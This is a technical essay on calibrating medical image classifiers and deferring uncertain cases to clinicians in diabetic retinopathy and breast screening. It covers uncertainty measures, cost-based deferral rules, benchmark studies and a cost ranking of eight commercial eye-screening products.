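*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studied software that analyzes videos of gallbladder operations and confirms when the surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely. The researchers calibrated the software to keep its false confirmation rate at or below 10%. It met that limit overall, but the rate was 17% to 21% in videos that experts disagreed about. Counting errors in those videos 5 or 11 times as heavily during calibration only reduced their rate to between 16% and 19%.

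The direct solution is to calibrate each group separately, but this can give small groups many more false positives. Suppose 180 of the 200 diseased validation cases belong to a large group and 20 to a small one, and the network ranks patients equally well in both but gives lower scores in the small group. For 85% sensitivity with 95% confidence, the threshold can miss at most 18 diseased cases in the large group and none in the small one. For the weaker test from before, about 28% of healthy people in the large group will get a false alarm, compared with about half in the small group. The difference comes entirely from the lack of data. With 200 diseased cases of its own, the small group would have about the same false positive rate as the large one.

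More data does not help if the images are harder to read. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that a commercial system's AUC fell from 95.5% in women with the least dense breasts to 85.7% in those with the densest. Assuming bell curves of equal width again, holding sensitivity at 85% in both groups would produce false alarms for about 9% of healthy women with the least dense breasts and 32% of those with the densest. In the surgical study, extending the guaranteed limit to disputed videos cut the share of adequate views that one version of the software confirmed in time from 33.2% to 10.7%. A service may decide that human readers would serve such a group better.

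If a service calibrates thresholds for ten groups at 95% confidence each, there is a 40% chance that at least one group misses its sensitivity target. Keeping that chance to 5% means allowing each group only a 0.5% chance of missing, which raises the smallest usable calibration set for an 85% target from 19 cases per group to 33.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which means 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms per group. Their own data on almost 116,000 women included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. At the disease prevalence in London eye screening, 1,200 to 1,600 people per group would provide the same number of cases, so a large eye programme could check sensitivity separately by age and ethnicity. It would need complete records of both, and Kelly and colleagues found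 that NHS breast services do not record ethnicity consistently.

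## Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

With a single threshold, the network diagnoses every patient, including those whose photographs it grades badly. A service can instead use the network's diagnosis for clear cases and defer the rest to a human reader. Which cases it should defer depends on how serious each type of error is, how much the reader's time costs and how well the reader grades difficult photographs. Most studies of Bayesian networks for retinopathy account for none of these factors. They defer the cases with the most uncertain predictions and measure performance on the remaining cases, but that performance is a poor guide to how many patients with retinopathy the whole service will miss.

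### The cost of asking a reader

Suppose a missed case costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and a reader who is always right costs 0.5 per patient. For a patient with probability of disease *p*, the expected costs are

call positive: 1 − *p*

call negative: 10 × *p*

defer: 0.5

Deferring is cheapest when both diagnoses would cost more than 0.5, which happens when *p* lies between 5% and 50%. If the reader costs *r*, the rule is to defer when

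*r*/C_FN < *p* < 1 − *r*/C_FP.

A service should never defer to a reader if a reading costs more than 0.91. For a patient at the ordinary decision threshold of 9.1%, either diagnosis has an expected cost of 0.91, and for every other patient the better diagnosis has a lower expected cost.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form: abstain when the expected cost of the best prediction exceeds the cost of abstaining. If both errors cost 1 and deferral costs *c*, the model defers when the probability of disease is between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability matters little. With *c* at 0.2, patients at 88% and 96% both get a positive diagnosis because both are above 80%. In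 the example with unequal costs, the network therefore needs accurate probabilities around 5% and 50%, and no longer around 9.1%.

The table applies the costs to the invented network from the earlier sections, with its 1,000 people grouped by score.

| Score | People | With disease | Cost if called positive | Cost if called negative | Cost if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or more | 125 | 90 | 35 | 900 | 62.5 |
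| 0.10 to 0.30 | 160 | 20 | 140 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 185 | 10 | 175 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Below 0.05 | 530 | 5 | 525 | 50 | 265 |

Choosing the lowest-cost action in each row gives a total of 257.5 units, compared with 325 for the best single threshold. The service defers 345 people, and the 160 with scores from 0.10 to 0.30 account for 60 of the 67.5 units saved. Deferring the other 185 saves only 7.5 units, so a service with few readers could choose not to defer them.

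Many studies defer the patients whose predictive mean has the highest entropy. Entropy peaks at 50% and falls equally on both sides, so it is the same for a patient with a 6% chance of disease as for one with a 94% chance. With the costs above, deferring the first patient lowers the expected cost by 0.1, while deferring the second raises it by 0.44, because a positive diagnosis would almost certainly be right. If clinicians have time for only a few patients, the service should start with those near 9.1%, whose best diagnosis has the highest expected cost. Ranking by entropy instead puts patients near 50% first, where deferral saves nothing.

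Real networks estimate probabilities with some error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal, and proposes a separate deferral threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a related method that picks two points on the ROC curve, one for each end of the deferral range, to minimize the total cost on known cases. The two rules are equivalent in theory, but the paper cites experiments in which the ROC method did better on real data. An eye service could easily use this method because it has plenty of graded photographs for testing pairs of thresholds.

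### What the predictive spread adds

The expected cost of each diagnosis depends only on the predictive mean, and deferring to a perfect reader costs the same for every patient. The rule above therefore does not depend on predictive spread, even though the service can now defer. It would give the same decision for the two photographs from the first section, although the predictions for one all lay near 0.50 and those for the other ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

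Spread is useful when it helps predict how much a reader will improve on the network's estimate. Suppose a reading costs 0.1 and the first photograph is so blurred that an expert can't improve on the network's estimate of 50%. The expert's best answer is still "positive", with an expected cost of 0.5, so deferral raises the total to 0.6. If the second photograph comes from an unfamiliar camera but an expert can read it easily, deferral reduces the cost from 0.5 to 0.1. A service would have to check on its own cases that its readers do better on photographs with a large spread.

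*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) bases a rule on this idea: defer when the expected regret exceeds a fixed cost. Regret is the extra loss from a prediction compared with the prediction one would make if the true model were known. With equal error costs and a positive diagnosis, the regret averaged over the five predictions is 0.012 for the first photograph and 0.32 for the second. When a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the averages fall to 0 and 0.09, because only one of the ten predictions, the 0.05, is below the new decision threshold of 9.1% and would have changed the diagnosis.

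*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the common measures of spread are also forms of expected regret, but for other losses. Mutual information, the disagreement term in the entropy formula from the first section, is the expected regret for log loss, and the variance of the predictions is the expected regret for squared error. Neither measure takes the clinic's costs into account, so the predictions for a photograph can have a large spread that makes no difference to the diagnosis.

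The distinction could also guide what happens after a case is deferred. If the spread is large, an experienced grader could look at the same photograph. If entropy is high but the spread is small, a better photograph or a scan may be more useful, since a second opinion on the same blurred image may add little.

### The first retinopathy experiment

Leibig and colleagues applied this approach to retinopathy in 2017. Earlier networks diagnosed the disease without any tested measure of how reliable the diagnosis was. The researchers wanted their system to act like a junior doctor who asks a more experienced colleague about difficult patients. Their term for deferral is "decision referral".

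Leibig and colleagues used 35,126 training photographs and 53,576 test photographs from a competition on the website Kaggle, plus 1,200 photographs from the French Messidor collection for testing only. Clinicians had graded the Kaggle images from 0 to 4, and about 73% showed no retinopathy. The researchers trained one network to detect mild disease or worse and another to detect moderate disease or worse. Both networks used dropout after every convolutional layer, which switched off a fifth of the units at random. For each test photograph, the researchers made 100 passes with dropout on, which took less than 200 milliseconds. They used the average of the outputs as the prediction and their standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty.

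They then removed the photographs with the largest standard deviations and measured performance on the rest. For moderate disease or worse on the Kaggle images, the AUC rose steadily:

| Share deferred | AUC on the remaining photographs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 95.6% |

On Messidor, the AUC for the same task rose from 95.5% to 97.8% with 30% deferred. Removing photographs at random had no such effect.

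A better network could raise AUC as much as deferral did. Leibig and colleagues also tested JFnet, a competition entry that used photographs of both of a patient's eyes together. Its AUC was 94.7% with nothing deferred, the same as their own network's AUC after a fifth of the photographs were deferred. Deferral raised JFnet's AUC only to 95.6%.

The researchers compared their method with two alternatives. In the first, they switched dropout off and used the entropy of the network's single prediction to measure uncertainty. This helped less than their method, and for mild disease it did worse than random deferral until about 30% of the photographs had been deferred. In the second, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces its own uncertainty estimates, to the features in the network's last hidden layer. It matched the dropout network when nothing was deferred but did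 worse once deferral began. The preferred fitting method failed to converge, so the researchers had to use a cruder one, which kept the Gaussian process from performing at its best.

With dropout on, the entropy of the average prediction worked about as well as the standard deviation, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from a better predictive mean. This fits the theory above, in which the mean is enough unless the reader's accuracy varies from case to case.

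Leibig and colleagues report in their abstract that the networks exceeded the NHS figures for human graders, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, after deferring 0% to 20% of cases. The results section gives a range of 0% to 30% for the Kaggle images because it also covers the British Diabetic Association's older standard of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On the Messidor images, the networks met both standards without deferring any cases. The networks' sensitivity and specificity were measured only on the photographs they did not defer.

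The photographs with the most uncertain predictions were often ones that a doctor might also find difficult. Many had grades next to the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased". In one analysis, nearly 20% of the deferred photographs came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of those retained. But uncertainty was poor at detecting images that weren't retinas. When the researchers gave the networks everyday photographs, the uncertainty values overlapped heavily with those for the Kaggle retinas. A separate program trained to recognise normal inputs distinguished the two much better. A service therefore needs a separate check for unusable images.

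### Familiar and foreign photographs

Later studies turned this experiment into a standard test. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, trained several kinds of network on the Kaggle images, nine times each. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ordinary network by using the same trained weights for both and changing only whether dropout was on during testing. The two had almost the same AUC when no photographs were deferred, but the AUC with dropout was 2.9 percentage points higher when half were deferred.

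Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2020) found a similar pattern in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their method corrects a source of unstable training in variational inference for large networks: weight settings drawn from independent bell curves almost always lie far from the average setting. When they deferred 30% of the photographs, the AUC of their radial network rose from 94.3% to 96.8%. The AUC of an ensemble of three ordinary networks rose from 93.9% to 97.2%, and an ensemble of three radial networks reached 98.1%.

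Band and colleagues extended the benchmark with a larger network and more methods, and Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, added data from a Finnish hospital. For a more difficult test with photographs from another country, both groups, like Filos and colleagues, trained networks on the American Kaggle images and tested them on the Indian APTOS collection. The table gives the AUC with no deferral and with the more uncertain half of the cases deferred.

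| Study | Method | American photographs | Indian photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filos and colleagues | Ordinary network | 82.0% → 84.9% | 73.8% → 76.3% |
| Filos and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | 82.1% → 87.8% | 74.0% → 79.9% |
| Band and colleagues | Ordinary network | 87.4% → 91.1% | 92.2% → 80.1% |
| Band and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% → 95.3% | 94.0% → 87.4% |
| Band and colleagues | Variational inference, independent bell curves | 83.3% → 85.5% | 91.4% → 93.8% |
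| Jaskari and colleagues | Ordinary network | 95.0% → 97.4% | 95.5% → 88.8% |
| Jaskari and colleagues | Monte Carlo dropout | 95.7% → 98.4% | 95.2% → 86.2% |

Deferral improved the results of every method in the table on American photographs. On Indian photographs, it improved the results of all the methods that Filos and colleagues tested but worsened those of most methods in the two later studies. The exception in the table, variational inference with independent bell curves, had one of the lowest AUCs on American images in Band and colleagues' study. A service that chose its method by performance on familiar photographs would therefore have avoided the method in the table that handled the change of country best.

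This did not show in the AUC without deferral, which was higher on the Indian images than on the American ones in Band and colleagues' test. Nearly all the methods passed the point at 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian images, but only the dropout networks did on the American images. The predictions on the Indian images were good overall, but using the uncertainty estimates to choose which ones to defer selected the wrong ones.

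AUC can fall without the error rate rising, however. When Band and colleagues deferred 70% of the Indian photographs, the dropout network's AUC fell to 65.3%, but its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.2%. This can happen when most of the retained photographs belong to one class and the few from the other class get confident wrong scores. Jaskari and colleagues suggest that differences in grading between countries may also explain part of the decline in AUC.

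Deferral worked better after a change in severity. Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on severe and proliferative cases. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy on the retained photographs reached 100% when about half were deferred. An ordinary network needed a deferral rate almost 20 percentage points higher to reach the same accuracy. But the ordinary network and two of the variational methods confidently misclassified many photographs, including severe cases that they labelled healthy, and in a working service a clinician would never see those photographs.

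An ordinary network can also give useful uncertainty estimates. Jaskari and colleagues found that deferring uncertain cases improved the ordinary network's performance on American, French and Finnish photographs, probably because they had regularized it strongly during training. The case for a Bayesian method is therefore weaker than the early comparisons suggest, and depends partly on how well the ordinary network was trained.

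### Five grades in a Finnish hospital

Jaskari and colleagues also had their networks predict the full grade from 0 to 4, which is closer to clinical work. They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement. This measure weights each error by the square of its size, so grading proliferative disease as healthy counts 16 times as much as being wrong by one grade.

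Entropy doesn't account for the size of an error. A network that gives equal probabilities to "none" and "mild" has the same entropy as one that gives equal probabilities to "none" and "proliferative". If both predict "none", the expected squared error is 0.5 for the first and 8 for the second. Jaskari and colleagues therefore developed a deferral measure from the expected penalty under kappa, which applies Chow's principle with a different table of penalties.

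On the Finnish photographs, a dropout network trained at the same hospital had a kappa of 80.3. Deferring half of the photographs by entropy lowered kappa to 72.1, while deferring half by the new measure raised it to 88.6. The result was reversed when a network trained on American photographs was tested on the Indian ones. Deferring by entropy then raised kappa from 83.0 to 95.9, and deferring by the new measure lowered it to 51.4.

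Part of these swings may occur because kappa tends to fall when most of the retained photographs have the same grade, even if the network makes no more errors. Still, the results don't support a service adopting any single uncertainty measure without testing it on local photographs.

### Uncertainty about serious disease

A network may disagree with itself about two harmless grades or about a harmless grade and a dangerous one. Mutual information adds all this disagreement together. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split it into a contribution from each grade:

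contribution of a grade ≈ variance of its predicted probability / (2 × its average predicted probability).

The contributions approximately sum to the mutual information. Dividing by the average matters for rare grades because a probability that is usually close to zero cannot vary much. Suppose the predictions for a grade have a standard deviation of 0.05. If their average is 0.50, the contribution is 0.0025. If their average is 0.06, which was typical of the most serious grade in this study, the contribution is 0.021, about eight times as much.

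Toure and Stephens combined 39,970 photographs from three public collections and merged the two most severe grades. They treated the two highest of the four remaining grades as critical and the other two as safe. They deferred the photographs with the largest contribution from either critical grade. Their main measure was the share of retained critical cases that the network classified as safe, averaged over all deferral rates. This was 28.5% with the new score, 43.6% with mutual information and 60.4% with entropy. The new score therefore gave a relative reduction of 34.7% compared with mutual information.

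The gain was smaller at a realistic deferral rate. With 20% of photographs deferred, the network misclassified 30.2% of the retained critical cases as safe, compared with 33.9% when it used mutual information. Even the lower rate means a sensitivity of only about 70% on those cases.

The advantage also depended on the Bayesian method. Those results came from variational inference, and the gain almost disappeared with Monte Carlo dropout, where the average was 41.9% for the new score and 42.5% for mutual information. Toure and Stephens also had a second score, which measures probability moving between safe and critical grades from one pass to the next. It reduced the average to 19.7% with dropout, and it also did best with an ensemble of five networks. A service would have to choose the score and the network together.

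The study compared ten deferral scores, but none was a cost-based range like the one from 5% to 50%. The network always chose the most probable grade, as if all errors had the same cost, so a patient with a 40% chance of critical disease could be called safe. A lower decision threshold might have caught some of the missed cases that the new score caught, without any measure of spread. Toure and Stephens show that uncertainty about serious grades is a better reason to defer than general uncertainty, but they do not show that either works better than applying the error costs to the predictive mean.

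### Counting the deferred patients

All these studies measure performance on the retained cases, which can make a deferral rule look either better or worse than it is. Suppose a network misses 30 of 100 patients with serious disease, so its sensitivity is 70%. It then defers 50 of the 100 to a clinician, including 45 it would have diagnosed correctly. It misses 25 of the remaining 50, so its sensitivity on retained cases falls to 50%. Yet the network now misses 25 patients instead of 30, and a clinician will look at the 50 it deferred.

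This probably explains why Toure and Stephens's miss rate with entropy rose as they deferred more photographs. It must have risen, because it was 40.1% when they deferred a fifth of the photographs but averaged 60.4% over all deferral rates. Deferring more cases can't add to the number that the network misses, so the rate can rise only if deferral removes correctly diagnosed cases faster than missed ones.

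Deferral can also make a network look better than it is, which is more dangerous. Suppose the invented network defers everyone with a score from 0.05 to 0.30. Among the cases it keeps, it finds 90 of the 95 people with the disease and clears 525 of the 560 healthy people. That gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%, far above the NHS figures for human graders. But those percentages leave out 30 of the 125 people with the disease, whose diagnosis depends on the human reader.

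Human graders miss few referable cases in ordinary screening, but deferred photographs are likely to be harder to grade. If a grader finds 80% of the referable cases among those deferred and clears 90% of the healthy people, the results for the whole pathway are as follows.

| | Disease found | Disease missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, on 655 retained people | 90 | 5 | 35 |
| Reader, on 345 deferred people | 24 | 6 | about 32 |
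| Whole pathway | 114 | 11 | about 67 |

The pathway has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 92%. That is better than the network alone at its threshold of 0.10, which finds 110 cases and raises 175 false alarms. But the readings cost 172.5 units, which brings the pathway's total cost to about 349, compared with 325 for the network alone. With a perfect reader, the same deferral range reduced the total to 257.5, so the pathway costs more than the network alone because of the reader's mistakes.

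The deferral rule should therefore include those mistakes. If the reader has sensitivity *s* and specificity *t* on deferred cases,

expected cost of deferring = *r* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × C_FN + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*) × C_FP.

With the figures above, deferring a case costs least only when *p* is between about 7.4% and 13.8%, a much narrower range than 5% to 50%. For the invented network, this means deferring only the 160 people with scores from 0.10 to 0.30, which lowers the total cost to 319, barely less than with no reader. If a reading cost 0.1 instead of 0.5, deferring across the original wide range would be worthwhile, with a total cost of about 211. The cost of a reading and the reader's accuracy can therefore matter more than which uncertainty measure the network uses.

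Deferral rates measured on single photographs can also understate the reader's workload. Suppose a network defers 20% of photographs, each patient has four, and a reader must see every patient with at least one deferred photograph. The reader will see 20% of patients if the deferred photographs all belong to the same patients, and about 59% if they are spread at random. A benchmark should therefore report deferral by patient, along with the errors of the network and the reader combined.

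A service also has to decide whether to fix the deferral rate or the uncertainty threshold. Band and colleagues suggest choosing the rate from the available expert time or from a target accuracy. A fixed rate keeps the workload predictable but defers the same share even when a new camera makes many more photographs difficult. A fixed threshold may defer more photographs in that case, but this would create a sudden queue for the readers.

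### Studies of the network and the clinician together

Breast screening has more evidence on the whole pathway, partly because records contain radiologists' original decisions and the cancers found later. In 2022, Leibig and colleagues published a simulation in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which software classified the mammograms it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. Combining the two raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 point compared with the radiologist alone, while the software handled 63% of the examinations. A model can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than the clinicians it works with, provided that its mistakes are mostly on the cases it defers.

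Learned deferral tries to send clinicians only the cases they judge better than the network does. A program identifies the scores for which this is true by comparing the network's scores and the clinician's opinions with the true diagnoses in past cases. In the example above, the reader found 80% of the deferred cases. If the reader found only 60% of those with scores from 0.10 to 0.30, deferring that group would cost 174 units, compared with 140 for calling everyone in it positive. A learned rule would therefore not defer the group, although a rule based only on the network's uncertainty still would.

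In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system of this kind called CoDoC. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The system learns from clinicians' past behaviour, but clinicians who see only deferred cases, and know why, may behave differently.

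The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, cancers that appeared between screening rounds counted as missed. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis had found 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

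The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from allocating readers by risk and how much from the marks on the images. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. The approach proposed in the retinopathy experiments goes further, because no person would look at the photographs that the network does not pass on. If the network confidently missed a case, it would go undetected at least until the next screening visit. To find out how often that happens, a service would have to send a random sample of the network's confident negatives to human graders, as English programmes already do with primary graders' negatives.

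## Commercial systems in eye screening, judged by standards and by costs

Eight commercial products graded the same London screening photographs, and only one met both NHS minimums for human graders, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. An external review for the UK National Screening Committee nevertheless preferred three others. The product that met both minimums never comes first when a service ranks the products by the cost of their errors.

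### Eight products on the same photographs

Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 vendors whose retinopathy software had, or might soon have, the European safety marking for medical devices. Eight accepted. The researchers ran all eight products on about 1.2 million photographs from all 202,886 visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. The vendors never saw the human grades, and none had used these photographs to develop their software. Complete grades existed for 201,438 visits. Human graders judged 5,622 of these ungradable and found referable disease in 24,479 (12.5%) of the other 195,816.

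The table gives the results in per cent. The last column also counts ungradable sets as referable, because these patients need a further examination.

| Product | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity for R1 with maculopathy | Sensitivity for R3 | Sensitivity with ungradable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 30.5 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 95.9 |
| EyeArt | 98.2 | 60.2 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.8 |
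| EyeCheckup | 95.8 | 39.9 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 |
| OphtAI | 89.8 | 74.5 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 83.5 |
| DRISTi | 87.2 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 98.7 | 83.0 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 97.1 | 80.3 |
| MONA | 84.2 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 96.8 | 75.2 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 75.4 | 79.5 | 97.7 | 78.5 |

Across the eight products, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the false positive rate from 13.5% to 69.5%. The products differed mainly in how much early maculopathy they found. All eight detected at least 95.8% of proliferative cases and at least 96.7% of pre-proliferative cases. The programme's primary graders detected 95.8% and 95.4%, respectively. Retmarker had the lowest sensitivity for referable disease but found more of the proliferative cases than four of the other products.

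Age affected some products much more than others. MONA detected 90.2% of referable cases in patients under 30 but 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, while EyeArt's sensitivity fell only from 99.2% to 97.5%. DRISTi's false positive rate rose from 25.4% at ages 30 to 44 to 66.4% in the oldest group. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that poor photographs are the cause, since cataracts and small pupils are common in old age and human graders also do worse on these patients. Ethnicity mattered less for most products, but DRISTi and Retmarker were each about seven percentage points less sensitive in Black patients than in white patients.

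Few of the missed cases were urgent. Of 18,887 people with referable disease and good eyesight, each product missed 5 to 24 whom the programme had referred urgently to an eye department and 6 to 56 whom it had referred less urgently. The programme had placed most of the other missed patients under surveillance, with new photographs after one, three or six months.

A simple eye chart can catch some of the cases the products miss. When the researchers also counted everyone with eyesight of 6/12 or worse as positive, sensitivity rose to between 87% and 99%, so all eight products would have passed the 85% minimum. Between 35% and 77% of visits then needed a human reading.

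### Why the reviewers favour products with low specificity

Remidio is the only product that meets both minimums, with 87.0% sensitivity and 80.9% specificity. These figures exclude the ungradable sets, and including them lowers its sensitivity to 80.3%, which is below the minimum. MONA misses the sensitivity minimum by less than one percentage point.

The external review that the UK National Screening Committee published in 2026 compares the products with the primary graders, who found 94.6% of referable cases in the same data. EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC did at least as well in every age and ethnic group. The reviewers therefore consider such software suitable for a trial in the NHS, although the three products have specificities of only 60%, 40% and 31%. A 2025 specification for such software, which a panel of stakeholders agreed by consensus, similarly requires sensitivity for sight-threatening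 disease at least equal to the current state of the art, rather than a fixed percentage.

The reviewers can accept a low specificity because, in the pathway under consideration, a positive result sends the photographs to a human grader rather than the patient to a hospital. The London study counted a result as positive if the software found any retinopathy, could not assess the photographs or failed for a technical reason. The software acts without a human only when it clears a patient, so it applies only the lower threshold of the deferral range from the previous section. If a missed case is as bad as 100 human readings, that threshold is 1%, and a good triage product should flag many healthy people.

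Many of the false positives are people who do have disease, but not at a referable level. EyeArt flagged 84.5% of visits with background retinopathy alone and 26.4% of those with no retinopathy. At these rates, about half of its roughly 68,000 false positives had background retinopathy. Secondary graders already check such cases.

If EyeArt replaced the primary grader, secondary graders would still have more work. They would read every positive set and a random 10% of the negatives, or about 536 sets per 1,000 visits. They now read roughly 374, judging by the final grades. The figure would be about 305 with MONA and 761 with NEC. MONA's is lower partly because it clears more than half of the patients with background retinopathy. Any of the three products would eliminate the 1,000 primary readings.

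### Net benefit and decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to compare tests at different cost ratios in their 2006 paper on decision curve analysis. Their measure, net benefit, is

net benefit = (true positives / people tested) − (false positives / people tested) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *t* is the decision threshold. Since the threshold that suits a given cost ratio is 1/(1 + cost ratio), the factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is simply 1 divided by the cost ratio.

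Per 1,000 gradable visits in London, EyeArt finds about 122.8 of 125 referable cases and raises 348 false positives. At a cost ratio of 20, its net benefit is (122.8 − 348/20)/1,000, or 0.105, equivalent to finding 105 cases per 1,000 visits with no false positives. MONA's net benefit is 0.099, compared with 0.081 for flagging everyone and zero for flagging nobody.

A decision curve plots net benefit against *t*, alongside the curves for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. A reader who is unsure of the exact cost ratio can see which test is best over the plausible range. For a given group of patients, ranking tests by net benefit always gives the same order as ranking them by total error cost, because net benefit equals prevalence minus the cost per person divided by the cost ratio.

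Critics have objected that the original method ignores the cost of the test. Its supporters answer that an analyst can subtract this cost, expressed in true positives. A more recent dispute concerns the confidence intervals and significance tests that several statisticians proposed for net benefit. Vickers and three colleagues replied in 2023 that a service that must decide now should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They argued that statistical uncertainty should instead inform whether to pay for more research. Their argument applies to a choice between two products that a service could equally well buy, but it is weaker when one option is the existing service, because switching costs money and is hard to reverse.

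Decision curves normally assume that the user can move the threshold as the cost ratio changes. The main London results give one operating point per product, so they show only how well each product's chosen setting suits different cost ratios.

### Ranking the products by cost

The next table applies the cost formula to 1,000 gradable London visits, of which 125 had referable disease. One unit is the cost of one false positive, here an unnecessary human reading. The last row assumes that an expert reads every set without error.

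| Option | Missed cases | False positives | Cost at ratio 5 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 19.8 | 118 | 217 | 513 | 2,093 | 6,043 |
| Remidio | 16.3 | 167 | 248 | 492 | 1,792 | 5,042 |
| OphtAI | 12.8 | 223 | 287 | 478 | 1,498 | 4,048 |
| EyeArt | 2.3 | 348 | 360 | 393 | 573 | 1,023 |
| NEC | 1.6 | 608 | 616 | 641 | 771 | 1,096 |
| Perfect reading of everyone | 0 | 875 | 875 | 875 | 875 | 875 |

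MONA has the lowest cost up to a cost ratio of about 13, and EyeArt has the lowest from there to about 400. NEC's slightly higher sensitivity makes up for its 260 additional readings only above that ratio. The other three products never have the lowest cost, because EyeArt misses fewer cases and raises fewer false alarms than DRISTi and EyeCheckup, and MONA does better than Retmarker on both measures.

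Remidio is the only product that meets both NHS minimums, but it does not have the lowest error cost at any cost ratio. It comes close at a ratio of 13, where Remidio, MONA and EyeArt all have costs between 375 and 379 units. MONA is better at lower ratios and EyeArt at higher ones. The reviewers' emphasis on sensitivity leads to a better choice if missed cases have a high cost, but it does not distinguish EyeArt from EyeCheckup, which misses more than twice as many cases and raises 178 more false alarms per 1,000 visits.

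NEC loses its advantage at high ratios if the service can also have people read every set. Perfect human reading of every set costs less than MONA above a ratio of 38 and less than EyeArt above a ratio of about 234, which is well below the ratio at which NEC starts to cost less than EyeArt.

Real graders are not perfect, however, and the effect of their errors depends on which of the reviewers' two proposed roles the software takes. In the first, the software replaces the primary grader. By the study's reference standard, primary graders missed 5.4% of referable cases and EyeArt missed 1.8%, so EyeArt would miss fewer cases than people do now. In the second, the software filters images before the primary grader, who still reads everything it flags, so EyeArt's misses add to the grader's own. If the grader misses 5.4% of cases with or without the filter, the filter loses about 2.1 additional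 cases per 1,000 visits and is worthwhile up to a cost ratio of about 247.

The cost ratio is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' model of Chinese eye screening implied that a missed case is as bad as 17 to 52 unnecessary eye referrals. A human reading costs perhaps an eighteenth as much as a referral, so a missed case would be as bad as 300 or more readings. That ratio would rule out EyeArt as a filter if it applied to EyeArt's misses, but it is for an average referable case, and EyeArt's misses are milder than average. Applying EyeArt's results by grade to the London cases gives about 430 misses, of which about 410 were early maculopathy in an eye with only background retinopathy.

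Rudnicka and colleagues cite their earlier estimate that software triage could save the NHS £8–10 million a year for about two million people screened, or £4–5 each. If EyeArt saved that much and missed 2.25 cases per 1,000 people, the saving would be roughly £2,000 per missed case. At £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, £2,000 is equivalent to a tenth of a year in full health. Whether an EyeArt filter is worth using therefore depends largely on whether finding early maculopathy a year or so late does more harm than losing a tenth of a year in full health.

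### How firm the ranking is

The ranking compares the products at thresholds that their vendors chose, so it partly reflects those choices rather than the quality of the software. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, EyeArt with a higher threshold could match MONA's specificity of 86.5% and still find about 89% of referable cases. It would then comfortably meet both NHS minimums and have a lower error cost than MONA at every cost ratio. MONA would also meet both minimums with a slightly lower threshold. The calculation is approximate, but it shows that a narrow pass or fail is weak evidence of a product's quality. Six of the eight products had a second approved threshold, designed to detect more severe disease, which produced fewer false positives but also found less referable disease.

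A German study shows how much a threshold can matter. Poschkamp and colleagues (2025) ran the RetCAD product on photographs of 1,618 patients at a diabetes centre, 267 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The UK National Screening Committee's review includes their results.

| RetCAD threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 70.4% | 93.9% | 79 | 83 |
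| Adjusted to balance both errors | 86.9% | 82.7% | 35 | 234 |
| Set for referral | 93.6% | 69.1% | 17 | 418 |

Moving from the manufacturer's setting to the second adds 3.4 false alarms for each additional case detected, and moving from the second to the third adds about 10. The manufacturer's setting is therefore the best of the three only if a missed case is less than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. It also missed more than a third of the severe cases, while the lowest threshold missed about 3%. The researchers chose the new thresholds using results from the same patients on whom they measured the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

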